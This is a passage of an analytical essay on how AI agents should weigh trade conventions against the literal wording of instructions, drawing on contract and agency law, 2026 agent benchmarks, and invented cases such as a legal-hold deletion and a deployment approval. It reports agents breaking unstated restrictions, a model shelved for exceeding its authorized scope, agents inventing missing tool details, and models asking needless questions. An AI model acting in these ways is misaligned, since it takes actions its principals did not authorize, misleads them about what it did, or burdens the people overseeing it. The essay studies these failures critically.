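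Software projects offer better proof, because their files and history record what contributors do. In *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three models worked on 121 tasks in six Python projects, to which 160 conventions applied. In one task, Qwen 3.5 Flash added an option to Jinja, a tool for generating web pages. The model wrote tests and updated the documentation, and its code passed all 171 functional checks. But it did not add the entry that Jinja's contributor guide requires in the project's list of changes. The task description had not mentioned that entry.

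The researchers also built RepoNorm, a system that collects a project's conventions in advance and gives the agent a guide to them. The first two columns of results show average compliance with conventions that the task descriptions left out. The last two show in how many of the 121 tasks the code worked and met every applicable convention.

| Model | Compliance without guide | Compliance with guide | Fully successful without guide | Fully successful with guide |
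|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52.1% | 61.3% | 4 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 50.1% | 55.8% | 3 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 43.4% | 49.7% | 1 | 2 |

The improvement in full success is too small to be statistically reliable. General documentation of the code, without a list of conventions, made almost no difference to compliance. The agents could have opened Jinja's contributor guide themselves, so part of their problem was failing to look for conventions and treat them as binding.

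All three are small, inexpensive models, and stronger ones might do better. The researchers used GPT-6 Astra to help prepare the compliance checks but did not test it as a coding agent. None of the other studies in this section tested it either.

Most of these failures are also more like the case of the box carrier's broken vase than the horse meat case, because adding a line to a list of changes doesn't contradict a request for a new option.

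One task comes closer to a conflict. Tiktoken, a program that divides text into tokens, repairs certain malformed characters before it processes them. The task was to add a way of processing text in chunks, and the description told the agent to keep the repair on the ordinary path. DeepSeek V4 Flash kept it there but left it out of the new path. A comment in the existing code explains why the repair is needed, and the reason applies equally to the new path. One could still defend the omission on a literal reading, since a person who asks for the repair in one place and doesn't mention the other may not want it there.

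Many projects now write down their conventions for coding agents. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of such instructions, found at least one rule in 98.2% of projects' instruction sets and rules about code conventions or quality in 74.4%. Project files seem a good place to record conventions, because Huang and colleagues found in a small test of conflicting instructions that agents gave these files more weight than tool descriptions. But the median instruction set is 818 words long, and the results for prompts with 19 requirements suggest that agents will miss some of a long file's contents.

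### Weighing usage against a definition

The tests of the first error measure habits acquired in training, such as a tendency to use lists, rather than conventions that the model shares with its principal. For example, people who ban bullet points do not belong to a trade in which the ban means something else. Even when a habit happens to match a real convention, these tests cannot show whether the model followed it because the trade does. The tests of the second error use requirements closer to conventions, but the model does not have to decide whether the evidence for a convention is good enough to change what the words require.

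Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, come closest to this question. They told a model to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", and then had it complete a sentence like "The cat chased the tiny gray …". Across 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the redefined word (in this case "letter") from 0% to 59%.

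The researchers then placed a single sentence between the instruction and the test. When the instruction was to interpret "mouse" as "letter", a sentence that implied the reverse, such as "The letter eats crumbs", reversed the model's preference. The same sentence had almost no effect without a definition. When the instruction was to interpret "letter" as "mouse", an ordinary sentence about a mouse restored the ordinary answer.

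Under the Code, the first reversal is clearly an error, because an express definition prevails over a conflicting usage, and one sentence would not prove a usage. The second is easier to excuse, because telling someone that "letter" means "mouse" does not forbid them to say "mouse". The researchers tested only Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which is small and old by current standards, and they measured the probability of the next word. A newer agent deciding whether to pay an invoice might behave quite differently. They also cite Camassa and Shiller (2026), who found that repeated examples contrary to an instruction can lead models to follow the pattern instead, and that standard tests of ability were poor at predicting which models would do this.

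RepoNorm weighs evidence of conventions, but not against the wording of a task. In Jinja, its first candidate convention was that every function that reduces a list to a single value returns the project's "undefined" value when the list is empty. Five functions did so, but the one that adds numbers returned zero and the one that joins text returned an empty string, so RepoNorm limited the convention to functions that select an item from the list. It also did not count two functions that share code as independent evidence.

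That resembles Kirst's test of whether a practice extends to the kind of case in dispute. But in a sample of the conventions RepoNorm accepted, only 86% were correct, so an agent that relied on all of them would follow some mistaken ones.

### An experiment with a proven convention

No published study seems to set a proven trade convention against the literal wording of an instruction. The horse meat case suggests how to design one. Suppose an AI handles payments for a buyer, and its instruction reads, "Pay $50 a ton for scraps with at least 50% protein and $45 a ton for the rest." A delivery tests at 49.7%. The researchers give the AI one of three folders of equal length:

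1. The first folder contains nothing about how the trade treats test results.
2. The second contains an email from one seller, who says that everyone counts 49.5% as 50%.
3. The third contains the trade association's rules, statements by other buyers, and records showing that this buyer has knowingly paid full price for such deliveries.

Half of the prompts also contain a sentence excluding the convention: "Treat 49.9% as less than 50%, whatever the trade does." With three folders and two wordings, there are six conditions. The invented figures below show how often three models might pay $50 in four of these conditions.

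| Model | No evidence | One seller's claim | Strong evidence | Strong evidence, convention excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds up by habit | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Follows only the words | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Weighs the evidence | 5% | 15% | 90% | 5% |

A model that rounds up by habit looks as good as one that weighs the evidence if researchers test only cases with strong evidence of the convention. So does a model that follows only the words if they test only cases where the convention is excluded. Researchers can therefore tell the three models apart only by comparing results across conditions.

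Tests would also need to vary the convention. In half of the scenarios, the trade should be stricter than the wording. A delivery would have to test at 50.5% to count as 50%, and the delivery in question would test at 50.2%. A model that rounds up by habit would pay too much. Some scenarios should use invented products, so that the model can't know the answer from training. Others should include a delivery at 48.66%, like one of Hurst's, to see whether the model extends the convention to a case it doesn't cover.

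People who work in the relevant trades should set the correct answers for the real products, since the researchers could be wrong about a convention. The AI should be allowed to ask a question or flag the payment, and the researchers should record those responses separately from wrong payments.

With 40 scenarios, each in a lenient and a strict version, each condition would have 80 prompts, for 480 in all. A result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect the large differences in the table, but not to rank models that behave similarly.

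It would be useful to also test a vaguer exclusion, such as "These instructions are complete." This is equivalent to a merger clause, which did not keep trade usage out of Royster's contract. If models treat it like the specific exclusion, users could shut out useful conventions without meaning to. The researchers should also run a version with the evidence among hundreds of other files, without telling the AI to look for it. Qwen 3.5 Flash missed Jinja's list of changes even though the project's own guide required an entry, so a model that weighs evidence well when given it may still fail to find it.

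## Deciding between the convention and the words of an instruction

Once an AI has weighed the evidence of a convention, it has to decide what that evidence allows it to do. It can start with the court's four questions, though it rarely needs the one about admitting evidence. It should decide separately whether the convention exists and whether this principal follows it, which a court tends to decide together. It also has to consider whether it can ask its principal and whether anyone could undo its action.

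These changes turn the four questions into six steps. The steps are an untested proposal and don't come from any court or developer.

1. What shows that the convention exists, apart from the model's own impression?
2. Would this principal expect it to apply to this task?
3. Does it make an exception to the instruction, or does it leave the instruction with little effect?
4. Has the principal excluded it?
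5. Can the AI ask the principal before acting?
6. If the AI is wrong, can anyone undo the action?

The AI should follow the words if it lacks good evidence that the convention exists and that the principal follows it. It should also follow the words if the principal has excluded the convention, however strong the evidence for the convention is. If the convention would leave the instruction with little effect, the AI shouldn't adopt it without asking. The last two steps determine how much evidence is enough when the earlier answers are uncertain.

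A model's impression that "people usually do this" is weak evidence, because it may come from practice at other firms or from a habit the model picked up in training. A written policy is better evidence, and so are records of several people following the practice on different occasions. The AI should also look for occasions when someone did not follow the practice, since a search for supporting examples alone will find some for almost any habit. Nanakuli's proof was convincing partly because Shell could not name an earlier refusal of price protection.

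### What the law of agency adds

The law of agency governs people who act for someone else (the principal), such as brokers, managers and lawyers, so it covers how to read a principal's instructions more fully than sales law does. The standard American summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts often rely on it, though it isn't a statute.

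Section 2.02, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), lets an agent do what the principal's words or conduct express or imply, and whatever is "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. For example, an agent who has to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline. But in *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), a tax and estate planning lawyer had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement included in a hospital admission form.

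Under Section 2.02, if the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning governs. Otherwise the agent should read the instruction as a reasonable person in its position would, in light of the context. A practice the agent knows about is part of that context, although the section does not mention custom.

This ranking is the reason for the second step. Suppose a firm reports by fiscal quarter, but an AI knows from earlier work that one manager always means calendar quarters. The AI should give her calendar quarters, even if it can easily prove the firm's convention.

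Other statements of agency law mention usage explicitly. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental organization that drafts model commercial rules, includes "a general trade usage" among the circumstances that can show an agent's authority. Under California's *Civil Code section 2319*, an agent may do everything "necessary or proper and usual" in the ordinary course of business. Usage can also create a duty. Story wrote in *A Treatise On The Law Of Contracts* that an agent without instructions must follow the usage of the trade, and must pay for any loss if he departs from it without necessity.

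An express instruction overrides usage. Section 8.09 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) requires an agent to stay within its actual authority and to obey all lawful instructions. In the Wisconsin case *Hall v. Storrs*, the court said that clear and proper orders "leave no discretion with the agent". According to Chest of Books' *The Rights And Obligations Of Principal And Agent As To Each Other*, a chapter from an old treatise, an agent who has disobeyed "positive instructions" cannot defend himself by showing that he followed usage. He bears any loss, and any profit belongs to the principal.

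California has a similar rule for employees. *CA Labor Code § 2857* (Justia, 2025) requires an employee to follow the usage of the place where he works "unless otherwise directed by his employer", or unless doing so is impracticable or plainly harmful to the employer.

None of these rules requires the principal to name the usage, so agency law seems to require less than the Code's careful negation. That makes sense, because a principal doesn't have to bargain for a new instruction. But agency law has the same gap as the Code, because the agent must obey the instruction and what it requires depends partly on usage. "Delete all records" may or may not be a positive instruction to delete records that the firm never deletes.

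Courts have been more cautious when a custom would give an agent extra power. In the Arkansas case *Ozark-Badger Company v. Roberts*, a lumber company had fixed its manager's salary but given him no expense account for entertaining customers. The court held that custom could not extend an agent's authority unless the contract's language was technical or ambiguous, though the manager could charge the company for a business trip. The decision is a poor guide to custom generally because it relies on the ambiguity test that the Code later abandoned for sales, but the court's caution about enlarging an agent's authority is easier to defend.

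### Four invented instructions

A manager tells an AI to "delete all records older than 90 days". The firm has 10,000 such records, and 40 of them are under legal hold, so the firm must keep them as possible evidence in a lawsuit. The firm's written policy exempts held records, and according to the logs, staff kept them in each of the last eight deletions. The AI therefore has good evidence of the convention and good reason to think the manager expects it to apply. Following the convention still deletes 9,960 records, so the instruction keeps nearly all of its effect. The word "all" does not exclude the convention, just as a waiver of "all notices whatsoever" did not exclude the lenders' custom in *Pemberton*.

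So the AI should delete the 9,960 records, keep the 40, and report both numbers and why it kept the 40. It doesn't have to delay the whole job to ask. If the hold has expired, the manager can have the 40 records deleted tomorrow, but once deleted, they may be impossible to restore.

The exception doesn't depend on how few records are exempt. If 6,000 records were under hold, the firm would still want to keep them, although such a large share would be a reason to check the list before deleting anything. If the manager answered the report by telling the AI to delete the held records too, the AI shouldn't simply comply, because the hold protects the other side in the lawsuit and an agent's duty under section 8.09 covers only lawful instructions.

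The phosphate order is harder. Suppose a fertilizer company has a contract to buy phosphate at $60 a ton, and in January its purchasing manager tells an AI to order 31,000 tons in March. By March the market price is $45. Buyers in this trade treat such quantities as estimates, and the AI has good evidence that they often order less when prices fall. The full order would cost $465,000 more under the contract than on the open market.

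The AI should still ask before ordering less. If 31,000 is only an estimate, it barely limits the order, and the convention does not supply another figure, so the AI would have to pick the quantity itself. A smaller order might also start a dispute with the supplier, as it did for Columbia, and the manager should decide whether to risk that.

Under section 3.09 of the Restatement of Agency, an agent's authority ends when events should lead it to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. A 25% fall in the price might be such an event, or at least a reason to check. But the rule would only stop the AI from placing the order, not authorize it to place a different one.

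The AI's question to the manager needs to include the two prices, the $465,000 difference and the evidence about the trade. The Restatement requires an agent to disclose all the material facts when it seeks consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. The AI is not being disloyal, but the manager also needs the facts to make an informed decision. If the AI can't reach her before the deadline and the contract allows monthly orders, it can order the first month's share, about 2,600 tons, and leave the rest open.

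In another firm, an engineering manager tells an AI, "Do not deploy without my approval." To deploy is to release new code to the product's users. The AI has just finished a one-line fix, and the team habitually deploys small fixes without asking anyone. Suppose it deployed 200 of the last 210 small fixes without approval, which is very strong evidence of the habit.

A court applying the Ninth Circuit's test might well accept this convention, because the manager did not mention small fixes and an exception for them would not totally negate the instruction, since large releases would still need approval. The AI should still follow the words. The manager has kept a decision for herself, and an AI that decides which fixes are small enough to skip approval is making part of that decision. She may also have given the instruction because of the team's habit. Asking is easy, since the instruction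 already identifies whom to ask, and a bad fix may affect users before anyone can withdraw it.

The habit is also limited evidence of the AI's authority. According to Chest of Books' *Extent Of Agent's Authority*, authority that arises from repeated acts with the principal's tacit assent extends only to "acts of a similar nature". The manager has tolerated small deployments by engineers she knows, but that doesn't show she would tolerate them from an AI. If the AI's questions become tiresome, she can approve a type of change in advance, such as spelling corrections on help pages.

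The last instruction is "Use US dates here although the rest of the project does not." Every other file in the project puts the day before the month, so the convention is clear, but the manager has expressly excluded it for this file. The AI should write October 7, 2026 as 10/07/2026 and doesn't have to ask. It shouldn't change the dates in other files or infer that she also wants American spelling.

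The AI may still know something that she does not, for example that another program reads this file and expects the day first. That program would reject 10/25/2026, because there is no twenty-fifth month, but it would read 10/07/2026 as July 10 without reporting an error. It would misread 132 dates a year this way, the 1st to the 12th of each month except dates like March 3, where the month and day numbers match. The AI should warn her about this and still use US dates.

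If she had written only "Use US dates here", she might not know the convention, like the novelist who wanted single spacing. A note that the other files use a different date format would then be more useful.

### Doing less and doing more

The deletion and deployment cases suggest that a convention is usually safer to follow when it makes the AI do less than the words allow, as in the deletion case, than when it would let the AI do what the words forbid, as in the deployment case. When the AI does less, the principal has still authorized everything it does and can usually order the remaining work later.

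Agents seem to need more help following restrictions than finishing their work. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 48 tasks such as setting directory permissions. Each model ran in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. Each task had a complete version and six others that left the goal, the context or the restrictions unclear or unstated. Across 20,160 runs, unclear or missing restrictions lowered the completion rate by 2.1 percentage points and compliance with the restrictions by 73 points.

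Part of that fall was unavoidable, because the graders enforced restrictions that nobody had told the agents about. A firm's convention is different, because an agent can often find it in the firm's policies or records. Still, the result shows that a finished task is poor evidence that an agent respected the limits its principal had in mind.

The rule needs a qualification, because usage may add incidental acts where the instruction is silent. The driver told to "take this package across the country" may buy gasoline even though the instruction doesn't mention it, and no sensible principal would object. The caution applies when the words forbid the act, or when the added act is large enough that the principal would expect to decide on it.

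Conventions that narrow an instruction can also cause harm when they accumulate. If an AI follows ten conventions and each leaves out 5% of the remaining work, it does only about 60% of what its principal asked for, even though each exception may be reasonable. The AI should therefore report what it has left out, as it does with the 40 records.

Following a convention even once can cause permanent loss. Suppose a manager tells an AI, "Copy all 60 databases before we erase the old server at midnight." The team usually leaves test databases out of its copies, and 12 of the 60 are test databases, so the AI follows the convention and copies 48. At midnight the team erases the server, including the only copy of a customer's data, which an engineer had put in a test database.

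Like the convention about legal holds, this one has good evidence behind it and narrows the instruction while leaving most of its effect, but following it by mistake could do more lasting harm. Keeping 40 unnecessary records or copying 12 unnecessary databases would do little damage, whereas deleting a record or failing to copy a database may be permanent. The safer choice is therefore whichever the principal can still correct. That often means doing less, but here it means carrying out the instruction as written.

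Obeying a prohibition can cause harm too. The statute in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* allows an agent to disobey instructions if that is clearly in the principal's interest and there is no time to communicate. Suppose a fruit dealer has told an AI not to sell peaches for less than $2 a pound. On Saturday night the refrigeration fails, and the peaches will be worthless by Monday. A cannery offers $1.20 a pound for all 5,000 pounds, but the dealer doesn't answer the AI's messages. If the AI obeys, the dealer loses $6,000 that he would almost certainly have wanted.

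A human agent in California could probably take the offer. It is less clear that developers should give AI agents the same power, because an agent trying to finish a task can too easily conclude that its principal would approve. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become better at completing complex tasks but did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The dealer can avoid most of the problem by giving permission in advance: "If the refrigeration fails and you can't reach me, take the best offer."

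Without that permission, the AI should first try whatever the instruction does not forbid. It could call another manager, ask the cannery to hold its offer for an hour, or look for cold storage nearby. In the deployment case, an AI that finds a security hole at three in the morning can wake the engineer on duty. If these measures fail, a strict rule against disobedience will sometimes cost the principal money, but the principal can estimate that loss beforehand and decide which emergencies deserve an exception.

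### How often models ask

In the phosphate case the AI should ask, but models differ greatly in how often they do. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave three models 100 sessions each on office tasks with some information removed. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through the work, and Claude's came 50% of the way through.

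Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", which seems unfair on this evidence. Every task lacked some information, so asking questions in about half the sessions is not obviously excessive, although a model could complete some of the tasks without it. *LHAW* (2026), the study that supplied the tasks, supports the label better. An AI judge examined the questions and found unnecessary ones in 38% of the GPT-5.2 trials that contained any. It found too little clarification most often in the Gemini models, at 31%.

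Those models are about a year old, but newer work describes similar problems. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to seek clarification either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. *AgentAbstain* (2026), by contrast, describes one benchmark in which ten models tended to ask too little, increasingly so as conversations went on, and another in which agents invented missing details for their tools instead of asking.

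Li and colleagues conclude that a model has to learn when to ask and how to ask as separate skills. Their training method rewards a question if the user's reply makes the correct answer more likely. It also rewards the model for asking when the query is ambiguous and penalizes it for asking when the query is clear. In the phosphate case, "Should I follow the usual practice?" would come at the right time but would be a bad question, because the manager couldn't answer it without the prices.

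The right time to ask depends on what information is missing. Gulati and colleagues also supplied that information themselves at fixed points in the work. The table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. The first two columns of results come from tasks with software tools, and the last from code repairs.

| When the agent got the information | Missing goal | Missing input | Missing rule or limit |
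|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| After 90% of the work | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

An agent that learned its goal early did almost as well as one that had known it from the start, but if it learned the goal after 30% of the work, its chance of success dropped to 0.50. Gulati and colleagues write in their abstract that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but their results for rules and limits contradict this. A coding agent that learned of a rule near the end still did better than one that never learned of it. Some of these figures come from small groups, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

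For conventions, this suggests that an AI should ask about a task's purpose before starting, but should raise a doubt about a restriction even when the task is nearly finished, as long as it can still revise the work. In the deletion case, a question would be useless once the records were gone.

Asking questions also cannot replace searching for conventions. The agents in *AM-Bench* received no answers to their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by substituting results from runs with complete instructions. They estimated that answers would have let the agents finish much of the unfinished work but would not have prevented most of the restriction violations. This is probably because an agent stops when it lacks a goal but has no reason to stop and ask about a restriction it doesn't know exists, such as a legal hold.

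The opposite danger is that the AI asks about everything. The studies report how often models asked too much, but not how much time the questions took from the people who had to answer. Suppose each question takes three minutes of a manager's time, worth $3. If the AI asks about 100 doubtful conventions in a day, she spends five hours answering, worth $300. She may also start to approve requests without reading them, and then her approval would be a poor check on the requests that matter.

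The AI should ask for clarification when the probability of a mistake times its cost exceeds the cost of asking. With a 5% chance of a mistake, a $3 question is worth asking only if the mistake would cost more than $60. The AI should therefore ask before risking a $465,000 mistake, but not about the date format in a draft. If 14% of the AI's conventions were wrong, as in the RepoNorm sample, the threshold would fall to about $21.

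This calculation depends on the AI's estimate of its own error, and an AI that has mistaken a habit for a convention will set the probability too low. It should therefore leave a wide margin for actions that nobody can undo. It can also make asking less of a burden by collecting its questions, asking them together before it starts, and keeping the answers. Once the manager has said that she means calendar quarters, her meaning takes priority over any convention of the firm under section 2.02.
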